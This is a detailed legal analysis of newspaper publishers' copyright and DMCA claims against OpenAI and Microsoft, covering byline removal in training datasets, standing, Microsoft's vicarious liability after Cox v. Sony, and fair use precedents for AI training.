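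The question should be easy to settle if the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Raw Story Media's *Notice of Motion* (2025) states that OpenAI gave Raw Story copies of its articles as they appeared in the training sets. The Richner publishers could ask for the same copies of their own articles and check whether the bylines are there.

### Who removed the bylines from C4

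The publishers also attach examples from the Long Island Herald and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in which C4 contains the full article but no title, byline, date or copyright notice. They infer from these examples that OpenAI removed CMI when it collected their work.

It doesn't follow, because OpenAI did not make C4. Common Crawl's software first turned the web pages into plain text, which strips out the code but keeps most of the visible words, including headlines and bylines. Researchers at Google then kept only lines ending in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark, and deleted lines containing phrases such as "terms of use". Headlines and bylines rarely end in a full stop, so the punctuation rule would remove nearly all of them. A copyright notice that ended with "All rights reserved." could survive, and The Washington Post's 2023 analysis of C4 found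 more than 200 million copyright symbols in it.

The examples therefore show how Google's filter treated articles from two newspapers. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl differently, scoring whole pages for quality, and its paper on GPT-3 describes the data it downloaded as plain text. If OpenAI downloaded the text files that Common Crawl provides, the Long Island Herald's headlines and bylines could have reached GPT-3 intact. OpenAI would still have copied the articles, but the thirty publishers that bring only the CMI count would have no claim over that data.

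### Whether a missing byline injures a newspaper

A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. The Supreme Court applied it strictly in 2021 in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. A credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Court ruled that only the people whose reports the agency had sent to businesses could sue over the error.

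OpenAI argues that a private training dataset is like a file that never left the agency. Judge Colleen McMahon accepted a version of this argument in November 2024 and dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's case. She held that removing authors' names from articles used for training is not a concrete injury unless somebody disseminates the result, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Raw Story Copyright, Training Lawsuit, for Now* (2024). She also thought the sites' true grievance was OpenAI's use of their articles, not the missing CMI. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now* reported that she doubted they could describe a qualifying injury. She rejected their amended complaint on 3 April 2025.

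Her remark about the true grievance also applies to the Richner publishers. They mostly want payment for the use of their journalism. Most of the thirty seem to be suing only over the removal of bylines because they lack the copyright registrations they need to sue over the copying.

Judge Jed Rakoff took the opposite view in The Intercept's case. He let the removal claim against OpenAI proceed in November 2024 and published his reasons the following February. He described copyright as a form of property and said the DMCA "adds another stick to the bundle of property rights" an author already holds. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explained that he saw the same kind of harm that courts had long recognised in copyright suits, even though this right was fairly new.

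Judge Stein sided with Judge Rakoff on 4 April 2025, the day after Judge McMahon's final refusal. In his opinion for the Southern District of New York (2025), he explained that *TransUnion* was about an injury resembling defamation, which requires a false statement to reach someone else. He instead compared the loss of CMI to copyright infringement, which is a better fit because a person can infringe copyright by making a copy that nobody else sees. He also accepted that removing CMI could cost publishers subscriptions and licence fees by helping ChatGPT deliver their work to users while hiding where it came from.

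A panel of judges had just sent all these cases to Judge Stein, partly to prevent inconsistent rulings. OpenAI had asked for the transfer, citing the disagreement between Judges McMahon and Rakoff. Raw Story then asked Judge Stein to revive its case, which Judge McMahon had dismissed for lack of standing, but he refused in June 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies reconsideration of Judge McMahon's dismissal* (2025) reported that he disagreed with her view of standing but did not consider that an extraordinary reason to undo a final decision.

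Raw Story has appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation (Raw Story Media)* lists an opening brief from September 2025, but the court had not scheduled argument by May 2026. OpenAI's September 2026 brief cites no ruling in the appeal, and OpenAI would surely have cited one if it had won by then.

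The appeal could matter more to the Richner publishers than anything in their own case so far. If the court agrees with Judge McMahon, the thirty publishers would need to show that ChatGPT had given someone their text without its CMI, and they have no example of this. They could not sue in state court instead, because only federal courts hear copyright claims. OpenAI did not raise standing in its September brief, but a federal court must dismiss a case at any stage if it finds that the plaintiff has no standing.

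### How much detail a complaint needs

The table shows the first rulings on news publishers' CMI claims against OpenAI. The distribution claims come from section 1202(b)(3), which forbids knowingly distributing copies with the CMI removed.

| Publisher | Judge and date | Removal claim | Distribution claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Story and AlterNet | McMahon, November 2024 | Dismissed | Not brought |
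| The Intercept | Rakoff, November 2024 | Allowed | Dismissed |
| The New York Times | Stein, April 2025 | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Alden's dailies | Stein, April 2025 | Allowed | Dismissed |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | Stein, April 2025 | Allowed | Dismissed |
| Ziff Davis | Stein, December 2025 | Allowed | Allowed |

The Times had standing but lost because it did not allege enough facts. It argued that OpenAI must have removed CMI during training because ChatGPT's recitations of its articles had none. Judge Stein pointed out that the recitations were only excerpts, so the CMI could still have been in the training data. The Times also claimed that OpenAI's process removed CMI "by design", but it did not explain how.

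Alden's dailies and the Center for Investigative Reporting did explain how the removal allegedly happened, naming Dragnet and Newspaper and describing what each program discards. The Center added that OpenAI's skilled data scientists would have known how these publicly documented tools worked. Judge Stein considered this enough, at that early stage, to suggest that the removal was intentional. *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) noted that he had dismissed the Times's claim without prejudice, so the newspaper could try again. It evidently did, since OpenAI's September brief attacks the CMI allegations in the Times's third amended complaint.

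Richner Communications and the other publishers repeat the Times's phrase "by design" but also closely follow the Center's account of the two programs. That should get the claim past a motion to dismiss for the publishers whose text is in OpenWebText. The other 14 need the judge to accept that OpenAI treated Common Crawl the same way.

None of these publishers has kept a CMI claim against Microsoft. Judges Rakoff and Stein both found no facts connecting Microsoft to the removal. That is probably why the Richner publishers bring this count only against OpenAI.

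### Whether an excerpt is enough

Judge Stein held in April 2025 that the distribution claim requires a copy of all or nearly all of a work. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone who quoted a few paragraphs without a byline could be liable under the DMCA. The Times's examples did not meet this requirement because they were fragments, most of which stopped mid-sentence. Ziff Davis met it in December by alleging complete copies, both in ChatGPT's answers and in the WebText sample on GitHub. OpenAI had published the sample under a licence that allowed anyone to copy, distribute or sell it.

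The Richner publishers bring only the removal claim, so they avoid most of this problem. If OpenAI's dataset holds an entire Long Island Herald article without its title and byline, the copy is clearly more than an excerpt.

The newspapers also allege that ChatGPT removes copyright management information (CMI) when it answers users, whether it draws on its training or on pages it has just retrieved. This is much harder to prove. An answer that paraphrases an article is new text, and OpenAI could say that the answer never had a byline to remove. ChatGPT's retrieved answers also usually link to their sources, and OpenAI argued in Ziff Davis's case that such links are CMI. Judge Stein did not need to decide that point.

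### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says it was removing clutter. A model trained on raw web pages would learn to produce web code, so developers have to extract the readable text first. According to OpenAI, its scripts select text worth keeping and do not search for copyright management information (CMI) to delete, so the loss of a byline is only a side effect.

This explanation is believable because Dragnet's creators were trying to clean up web pages years before ChatGPT existed, and a copyright notice repeated on every page of a site is poor training material. It is less convincing for headlines, which are ordinary language and often the best short summary of a story. The publishers say OpenAI could have kept headlines by using another part of Newspaper's output.

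The publishers reply that OpenAI knew what its tools discarded and chose them for that reason. Their evidence of knowledge is stronger than their evidence of motive. They say themselves that OpenAI left out titles to make Newspaper's results consistent with Dragnet's, which is a technical reason unrelated to concealment. It does suggest that someone chose to leave the titles out, which helps to prove that the removal was intentional.

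The dispute is therefore about what "intentionally" means. OpenAI argues that knowing a tool will discard bylines is different from intending to discard them. It points out that a 1995 bill would have banned "knowingly" removing CMI, whereas the law Congress passed in 1998 says "intentionally". On that reading, the publishers would have to show that removing CMI was part of OpenAI's purpose.

OpenAI's most important precedent is *McGucken v. Shutterstock*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2026. OpenAI says Shutterstock stripped the hidden data from every image users uploaded, mainly to avoid viruses and protect personal information. The court ruled for Shutterstock because nobody had rebutted that evidence. OpenAI also cites *Beaulier v. Meta*, in which a judge in California dismissed a similar claim in August 2026 because keeping the useful parts of a text and discarding the rest did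 not show intent.

These rulings make the CMI claim weaker than it looked in April 2025. Judge Stein must follow the Second Circuit, but he could find that this case differs from the one it decided. Shutterstock had security and privacy reasons for deleting the data, while OpenAI mainly wanted better training text and, according to the publishers, could have kept some of the CMI. The public record contains no internal messages about whether to keep bylines, though such messages would help the publishers a great deal.

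### Whether the removal helped or hid infringement

Even if OpenAI removed the bylines intentionally, the publishers must connect the removal to infringement. They argue that a model trained on articles with their copyright notices intact would have been more likely to include those notices in its answers. Users who saw a notice might then have hesitated to reuse the text, they say, and the newspapers would have found out sooner that OpenAI had copied their articles. Under Second Circuit law, the infringement can be OpenAI's own or a user's.

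The first step in that argument is plausible but untested. Image generators trained on watermarked photographs have produced garbled watermarks, so a language model might well learn to add copyright notices. OpenAI objects that the experts for the news plaintiffs in the earlier lawsuits did not test this. They could have trained two small models on the same articles, one with the CMI and one without, and compared the answers.

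OpenAI also says users would usually have known where the text came from. Its expert examined the 68 alleged recitations in 108 million conversations and concluded that the source would have been obvious in 63. The expert worked for OpenAI, and 68 is a small number, but the finding makes sense for a user who pasted in an article's headline or opening. It is less reassuring about a user who asks about a town's library and receives a reporter's paragraph without credit.

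The publishers point out that OpenAI promises to cover some business customers' costs if ChatGPT's output infringes someone's copyright. Judge Stein counted a similar allegation in the Center for Investigative Reporting's favour. The promise shows that OpenAI foresaw infringement by users, but not that it expected missing bylines to contribute to that infringement.

OpenAI's other argument is that if training on the articles is fair use, it isn't infringement, so removing CMI to prepare the articles for training cannot have helped or hidden any infringement. This argument could defeat the training part of the claim for all 35 publishers. The federal judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by book authors in California, accepted this reasoning in June 2025. He thought it made no sense for Congress to excuse a fair use and then impose liability for removing "some boilerplate" along the way.

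Judge Stein could reject that reasoning, but it follows the wording of the law closely. The thirty publishers have avoided the registration rule by suing over CMI, but they may still lose because of OpenAI's defence to a copying claim they never brought. They would then have to rely on infringement in ChatGPT's answers, and they have no examples of their own. In March, the parties in the older cases asked to finish their written arguments on such questions by 6 November. This timetable made a decision before the end of the year less likely, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026).

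## How the suit tries to hold Microsoft liable

Only the five registered publishers are suing Microsoft, because the claim over copyright management information (CMI) is against OpenAI alone. Copyright law offers three routes to liability:

- Direct infringement: the company made or distributed the copies itself.
- Vicarious infringement: someone else made them, while the company had the right and ability to stop it and profited from the copying. It does not matter whether the company knew.
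- Contributory infringement: someone else made them with the company's help. Courts in New York used to hold a helper liable for knowingly contributing, but since March 2026 the helper must have intended the infringement.

The five publishers use the first two routes. They have no contributory count.

### What Microsoft did for OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $12 billion more later. It also built a supercomputer for OpenAI on Azure, its cloud computing service. When Microsoft announced it in May 2020, the supercomputer had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, which put it among the five most powerful publicly known systems in the world. In February 2023, Microsoft added an OpenAI model to its search engine as Bing Chat, which it later renamed Copilot.

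Those facts are public, but Richner Communications and the other publishers have much less support for the accusations that would connect Microsoft to the copying of articles.

| Allegation about Microsoft | Support in the complaint |
|---|---|
| It built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use | Microsoft's own announcement |
| It uses OpenAI's models in Copilot | Microsoft's public product launches |
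| It worked closely with OpenAI on creating the models | "Upon information and belief" |
| It helped to design the models, build the datasets and supervise training | "Upon information and belief" |
| Copilot takes text from the publishers' websites for its answers | "Upon information and belief" |
| It could have prevented the infringement | Stated as fact, without a source |

The publishers also quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said in 2023 that Microsoft builds the infrastructure for training OpenAI's models. He added, "They're innovating on the algorithms and the training of these frontier models." His remarks are good evidence that Microsoft supplied the machines, but they do little to show that it chose the text, since he described training as OpenAI's part of the work.

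The dates also weaken the claim that Microsoft took part in every step. OpenAI had built the WebText dataset and announced GPT-2 by February 2019, five months before Microsoft's first investment. Microsoft is therefore unlikely to have helped assemble WebText, though it could have had a larger role in the later datasets.

### Whether Microsoft copied the articles itself

The direct claim rests partly on the publishers' argument that both companies "jointly" made the copies involved in storing the articles and training on them, because OpenAI's datasets and models were on Microsoft's supercomputer.

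Owning the computers used for training may not be enough to make Microsoft liable for the copying. The 2008 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York on brief copies in computer memory also dealt with a cable company that let customers record television programmes on its servers. The court decided that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, even though the company owned and maintained the equipment. Microsoft could similarly argue that OpenAI made the copies used in training. That argument would be much weaker if Microsoft's engineers helped to choose the data or run the training. The publishers now allege this only on information and belief, so they need to prove it.

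Copilot is a simpler target because Microsoft operates it. Microsoft's crawler, bingbot, also builds the search index behind Bing, according to PPC Land, so Microsoft may both collect a newspaper's page and give users an answer drawn from it. But the five publishers have no example of Copilot repeating one of their articles.

The older news cases may produce a ruling on this first. The New York Times and the other news organisations have asked Judge Stein to hold Microsoft liable for retrieval and for Copilot's answers. They have not yet asked him to rule on the same issues against OpenAI because they want him to decide their request for sanctions first.

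### Whether Microsoft profited from copying it could have stopped

Vicarious liability developed from cases about employers and shops. In 1963, the same appeals court held a chain of stores liable for bootleg records sold by a separate business that ran the record counters. The chain had kept the right to supervise that business and took 10% or 12% of its sales. The chain was liable even though it did not know the records were bootlegs. A landlord who only collected a fixed rent would normally not have been liable.

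The publishers describe Microsoft as something like the chain of stores. They say it controlled the supercomputer, could have stopped the infringement, and profited by putting the resulting models in Copilot. Their wording closely follows the Times's 2023 complaint, which alleged that Microsoft "controlled, directed, and profited from" infringement by OpenAI companies. Microsoft did not seek to dismiss that part of the Times's case at the outset. According to Loeb & Loeb, it did seek to dismiss other claims, including contributory infringement and the removal of copyright management information (CMI).

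Control is probably the harder part to prove. Microsoft could presumably have switched off its computers, but the publishers cite no contract term that gave it a say over what OpenAI trained on. They mention that OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 "at Microsoft's behest". That suggests Microsoft had influence over who ran OpenAI, although the board had dismissed Altman without asking it, but such influence is different from power over training data. The agreements between the two companies would be better evidence, and the publishers could ask for them in discovery.

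The publishers must also show that Microsoft's profit comes from the infringement itself. Microsoft could argue that training a model on the Daily Hampshire Gazette doesn't lead anyone to pay more for Copilot. The publishers' best answer is OpenAI's own statement that it could not have built leading models without copyrighted works. If that is true, Microsoft's income from Copilot depends on the copying, though not on any one newspaper's articles.

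### Why the complaint gives two figures for Microsoft's stake

The publishers say near the start of their complaint that Microsoft will eventually own 49% of OpenAI Global, one of the OpenAI companies. Near the end, they put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about 27%, a figure from a different period.

Under the earlier arrangement, Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI Global's profits until it recovered its investment, and then hold 49%. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial business as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Microsoft's interest became a stake of roughly 27% in the new company.

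So the 49% figure was out of date when the publishers sued. The complaint by the Daily News and Alden's other papers contains the same sentence word for word, which suggests that the publishers' lawyers took it from an older filing. The publishers also attribute the 27% to Microsoft's additional $12 billion, but it resulted from the reorganisation.

The mistake shouldn't damage the claim much, because most of the alleged copying took place under the old terms, which still matter for deciding how Microsoft stood to profit. But neither percentage is a majority, and the publishers quote OpenAI's statement that its nonprofit foundation controls the group, so they will need to show control in some other way.

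### What the Supreme Court changed in *Cox v. Sony*

In their own suits, the Times and Alden's papers accused Microsoft of contributory infringement, which might seem the natural claim against a company that supplied money and computers. They alleged that Microsoft had helped OpenAI infringe, and that both companies had helped ChatGPT's users infringe.

In its first answer, which The Verge reported in March 2024, Microsoft compared its position with that of video recorder manufacturers, whom the Supreme Court had refused in 1984 to hold liable for what customers taped at home. The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, replied that those manufacturers had never claimed they needed to infringe copyright on a massive scale to build their products. Crosby's distinction holds for the copying involved in training, but Microsoft was responding to the claim about users.

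Judge Stein let the contributory claims proceed in April 2025. Under the law in New York at the time, a company was liable if it knew or should have known of the infringement and materially contributed to it. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, December 2025) warned that the Supreme Court might reject this standard in a case it had just heard.

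The case was *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who repeatedly pirated songs, and won a $1 billion verdict. An appeals court then rejected the vicarious claim and ordered the damages recalculated, but it upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the piracy.

On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. Knowing that customers infringe and continuing to serve them is no longer enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company induced infringement by actively encouraging it, or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially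 significant lawful use.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had gone too far. She would have left room for liability under the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* describes the concern that copyright owners would have little recourse against companies that make large-scale infringement possible.

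The *Cox* ruling did not change the test for vicarious liability, so the five publishers' second count survives it. IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026) explains that the Court treats vicarious and contributory liability as separate categories, and that only contributory liability was before it.

The newspapers sued three months after *Cox*. The decision would have been an obvious reason to leave out a contributory count, though they have not said it was theirs. They allege that Microsoft enabled training on copyrighted material and "knew or was willfully blind" to the source of the data. Before *Cox*, those allegations could have supported a contributory claim. They would no longer be enough, and vicarious liability does not require either.

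### Judge Stein's refusal to widen the older claims

The day after the publishers sued, the Times dropped its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by users. It wanted to keep its claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI infringe, and to rewrite it to fit *Cox*. *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) proposed to allege that Microsoft had both induced OpenAI's infringement and supplied services tailored to it. Alden's newspapers made a similar request.

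The Times told the court that its new allegations came from the two companies' own documents and testimony. Nearly all the details are blacked out in the public version, so nobody outside the older cases can check the evidence. In the readable text, the Times asserts that the main purpose of certain Microsoft services was to download copyrighted works and supply OpenAI with copies. If the hidden evidence supports this, Microsoft did much more than rent out computers, and the Richner publishers may be right in guessing that it helped build the datasets.

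Judge Stein refused both requests on 6 August 2026. The newspapers argued that the law had changed, that they had acted within three months, and that they needed no more evidence. He answered that *Cox* had abolished one theory and left the other two unchanged, so the newspapers could have used those from the start. He also thought that switching theories would mean reopening discovery into Microsoft's intent and the services it gave OpenAI. The operative text of his order, in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), also dismisses the claims about users with prejudice, so the newspapers cannot bring them again.

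The Times and Alden's papers then dropped their remaining contributory claims against Microsoft. Whitford (2026), in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*, reported that they could no longer allege that Microsoft was more deeply involved in training the models. That is true of those contributory claims, but the judge ruled on timing and did not decide whether Microsoft had encouraged OpenAI to infringe.

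The Richner publishers could still try despite his reasoning, since their case was only six weeks old. But they would need facts to support an accusation of intent, and the best evidence seems to be under seal in someone else's case.

### Microsoft's defence

A group of book authors refused to drop the same kind of claim, so Microsoft (2026) asked Judge Stein in September to dismiss it. The authors had called the supercomputer "bespoke" and "tailored" to OpenAI's needs. Microsoft replied that it had designed the machine to train language models, not to infringe copyright. It also pointed out that the same computers could have trained models on licensed books or books no longer under copyright, which the authors had said OpenAI could have used.

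This is a strong answer to a contributory claim after *Cox*, but a much weaker one to the vicarious claim that the Richner publishers bring. In the 1963 case, the chain was liable for the bootleg records even though its stores could have sold legitimate ones from the same counters.

Microsoft's broader defence is fair use. On 4 September it asked Judge Stein to rule in its favour on every remaining claim by the Times and Alden's papers. It argued that training a language model is "new and different and far beyond any previously existing use or market", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). It added that publishers can opt out of having Copilot retrieve their pages.

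If OpenAI's training was fair use, the vicarious claim over training would fail regardless of how much control Microsoft had, because there was no infringement for it to supervise or profit from. The five publishers could still sue over Copilot's answers, but they would have to show what Microsoft's own product copied.

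## Whether training on news articles is fair use

If OpenAI's training was fair use, the five registered publishers would lose the biggest part of their case. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists criticism, news reporting, teaching and research among the purposes that may qualify, and tells judges to consider four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
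- the nature of the copyrighted work
- the amount of the work taken, and how important that part is
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh these together. Purpose and market effect usually matter most.

No judge has yet applied the fair use factors to the Richner publishers' articles. The best guide is the consolidated OpenAI litigation. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations led by The New York Times ("the news plaintiffs") all asked Judge Stein to rule in that litigation without a trial. OpenAI wants him to hold that both training and retrieval are fair use, and the news plaintiffs want him to reject that defence. He can rule for either side only if the important facts are undisputed; otherwise the question goes to trial.

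### What courts elsewhere have decided

Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, listed three US rulings on fair use and AI training as of July. An appeals court upheld one of them in September.

| Case | What the company copied | Result | Main difference from the newspapers' suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, California, June 2025 | Books, some bought and some pirated | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | The authors did not claim that the model's answers infringed |
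| *Kadrey v. Meta*, California, June 2025 | Pirated copies of books by 13 authors | Fair use, for lack of evidence of market harm | The works were books, and the authors barely argued that AI text was flooding their market |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Summaries of court rulings | Not fair use | Ross was building a direct competitor, and its tool did not write text |

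*AI and the Fair Use Defense* (Reese and Pardini, 2025) calls the two California rulings groundbreaking, but the judges agreed on less than the results suggest. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup found training "spectacularly" transformative, meaning it used the books for a very different purpose. He compared it to a person reading books and later drawing on them to write something new. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed about the purpose but thought AI companies would usually have to pay anyway, because their products could badly damage the market for human writing. He ruled for Meta only because the plaintiffs had hardly any evidence of such damage. In a table, Contreras attributes the result to "poor lawyering".

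An appeal is unlikely to resolve their disagreement soon, because *Bartz* ended in a settlement. In July 2026, Judge Chhabria also refused to allow an early appeal on whether fair use can excuse downloading from pirate sites, according to Copyhype (2026).

*Ross* is the only one of these cases to reach an appeals court. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that wanted to build a legal search engine, asked to license material from Thomson Reuters's legal database, Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters refused. Ross then trained its tool on memos that another company had written using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points in a court ruling. In *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas, sitting in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, reversed part of his earlier decision and rejected fair use. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals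 court in Philadelphia, agreed on 29 September 2026 and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

*Ross* gives publishers some support. Ross lost even though its users never saw the headnotes, only passages from court opinions. OpenAI relies heavily on a similar point, that readers of ChatGPT's answers almost never see the articles it was trained on. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, concluded that the fair use analysis in *Ross* should worry generative AI defendants.

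But Ross had copied Westlaw's summaries to compete with Westlaw at the same task. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* reports that Thomson Reuters argued Ross had marketed its tool as a cheaper replacement. ChatGPT, by contrast, does many things that newspapers don't. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit itself distinguished Ross's tool from generative AI.

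The judges also held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not cover wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. If a one-sentence summary of a judge's ruling qualifies for copyright, a reporter's paragraph about a school board vote should too.

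None of these rulings binds Judge Stein. Trial judges do not have to follow one another, and the Third Circuit's decisions bind only courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, the Times made the same point about *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, arguing that the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit have already set the rules he must apply.

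### Purpose: informing residents or building a model

A 600-word story about the school board's 5–2 vote to close the town library tells residents what happened and gives them a reason to read on. OpenAI says it used such articles for an entirely different purpose, to extract language patterns and facts from an enormous body of text so that its models could write new text. In the book authors' cases, Microsoft called training "exceedingly transformative," according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

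OpenAI's best precedent is *Authors Guild v. Google*, usually known as *Google Books*, which the Second Circuit decided in 2015. Google had scanned more than 20 million books without asking the authors. Anyone could search the scans for a word and see up to three snippets of text from a book, each about an eighth of a page. The court found the search function highly transformative because it gave people information about books instead of letting them read them, and it gave little weight to Google's profit motive.

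Training is partly similar, because OpenAI used its copy of the library story as raw material for a calculation, not as something for its staff to read. But Google used its copies to lead people to the books and included links to places to buy them. A model trained on the library story does not lead anyone to the newspaper unless it also searches the web.

The news plaintiffs open their argument with *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. Andy Warhol had made a series of portraits of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died, Warhol's foundation licensed one to a magazine. The portrait looked quite different from the photograph, but the Court ruled 7–2 that the purpose factor in fair use favoured Goldsmith, who also licensed pictures of Prince to magazines. A new style or message is therefore not enough when someone uses the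 copy commercially for much the same purpose as the original. The Court called substitution, where the copy takes the place of the original, copyright's "bête noire". The news plaintiffs repeat that phrase, according to *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it* by Kint (2026), who runs Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers.

How *Warhol* applies depends on what counts as the use. If the use is the training run, its purpose is nothing like a newspaper's. If the use is building a product that answers "Is the library closing?", its purpose overlaps with that of a news story on the subject. Both sides say each use needs its own justification. The news plaintiffs divide the copying into five stages: acquisition, training, retrieval, outputs and one they have redacted, which Kint thinks involves dealings in copies between OpenAI and Microsoft. This lets them challenge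 each stage separately, but it also isolates the training stage, where no reader sees the copies. To win on training, they need the judge to consider what the model is meant to do.

*Google Books* offers support for considering what users can see when deciding whether the underlying copying was fair use. The judges approved the scanning only after examining what Google showed users and how it restricted access. They warned that the result could have been different if the design had given readers a substitute for the books.

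OpenAI's choice of training data is also somewhat at odds with its claim that it wanted only patterns and facts. It trained GPT-3 on WebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had recommended, several times over because it considered the text better. Kint argues that OpenAI was looking for quality that came from human work. This is a fair point about the text's value, although a company can value good writing and still use it for a new purpose.

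OpenAI adds that more than a billion people use its models and that the news plaintiffs do too. It describes ChatExplorer, an internal Times tool that runs on OpenAI's models. This argument may not help much, because Magistrate Judge Ona Wang had earlier refused to make the Times hand over evidence of its AI use, explaining that fair use concerns the defendant's use of the works, according to SDNY Blog's *New York Times’ AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft’s Fair Use Defense*.

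This factor probably favors OpenAI on training alone. Judges Alsup and Chhabria agreed on this point, though they disagreed on much else, and the books they considered were less factual than most news.

### Nature of the work: facts and the reporter's sentences

Courts allow more copying from factual works than from fiction, and more from published works than from unpublished ones. The library story is factual and published. OpenAI quotes a copyright treatise saying that newspapers "typically contain little expression" and should therefore be open to "liberal appropriation". Both California judges found this factor favoured the authors, whose books were more expressive, so OpenAI has a stronger argument on this factor than Anthropic and Meta had.

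The strongest counterargument comes from *Google Books*, the case OpenAI cites most. In that case, the Second Circuit wrote that news reports are factual works, but that nobody could seriously argue that this lets others freely copy and redistribute them.

The five registered publishers could strengthen their position on this factor by choosing long features over two-line notices, but the factor is unlikely to decide the case. The government, in its statement supporting OpenAI, expects both this factor and the amount taken to matter little.

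### Amount: whole articles in, very little out

OpenAI copied whole articles, which usually counts against fair use, but courts ask whether the purpose required it. A search engine for books has to scan every page, and a model trained only on headlines would learn little about how news stories develop. Both California judges accepted the copying of entire books because training required it.

OpenAI argues that fair use depends on how much text reaches the public. It notes that researchers for the *Google Books* plaintiffs extracted 16% of a book, while the news plaintiffs' experts recovered, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each article that yielded any. The comparison favours OpenAI, but the two figures are not quite equivalent. The 16% consisted of scattered fragments that took weeks to collect and that a reader could not have assembled into a usable book, whereas a few consecutive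 sentences from a news story can contain most of what a reader wants.

Google Books turned snippets off for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems because one snippet might be all a reader needed. A 600-word local news story is also short enough that an excerpt might replace it. This matters much more for retrieval than for training, where it matters only if the model later recites the story.

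In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), the Second Circuit rejected a fair use defence. TVEyes recorded about 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and charged businesses $500 a month to search the recordings. Clients could search for a word and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court thought the service was at least somewhat transformative, because it helped clients find material that would otherwise be very hard to locate. But most news segments are short, so the clips gave clients practically everything they wanted from Fox's programmes. OpenAI's brief in the news cases does not cite the decision.

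### Market effect: readers who no longer need the article

The news plaintiffs say that chatbots substitute for their journalism. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said the advantage of chatbots is that they "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of returning links. For example, a resident who learns from a chatbot that the library is closing may not visit the newspaper's website.

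OpenAI replies that copyright does not protect the newspaper from that loss. In *Google Books*, the Second Circuit imagined a student who needs to know what year Franklin Roosevelt contracted polio. A snippet from a biography supplies the date, so the student doesn't buy or borrow the book. The author loses a sale but has no copyright claim, because copyright does not cover the date. By the same reasoning, a newspaper cannot count the loss of a reader who wanted only the result of the 5–2 vote as harm under copyright law.

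To show harm that counts against fair use, a local paper has to identify readers who got its *expression* elsewhere, perhaps from a chatbot that repeated the reporter's account nearly word for word. There is little evidence of such harm from training alone, because models rarely recite the articles they were trained on.

OpenAI also says the articles are "old news". More than 95% of the Times works in dispute appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and OpenAI finds it implausible that a chatbot's knowledge of a 1970s article could reduce demand for today's paper. The Richner publishers' articles are newer, but the consultant found them in datasets that end in 2019. Few people still pay for a 2017 story about a library vote, though a newspaper that sells access to its archive could lose some of those customers.

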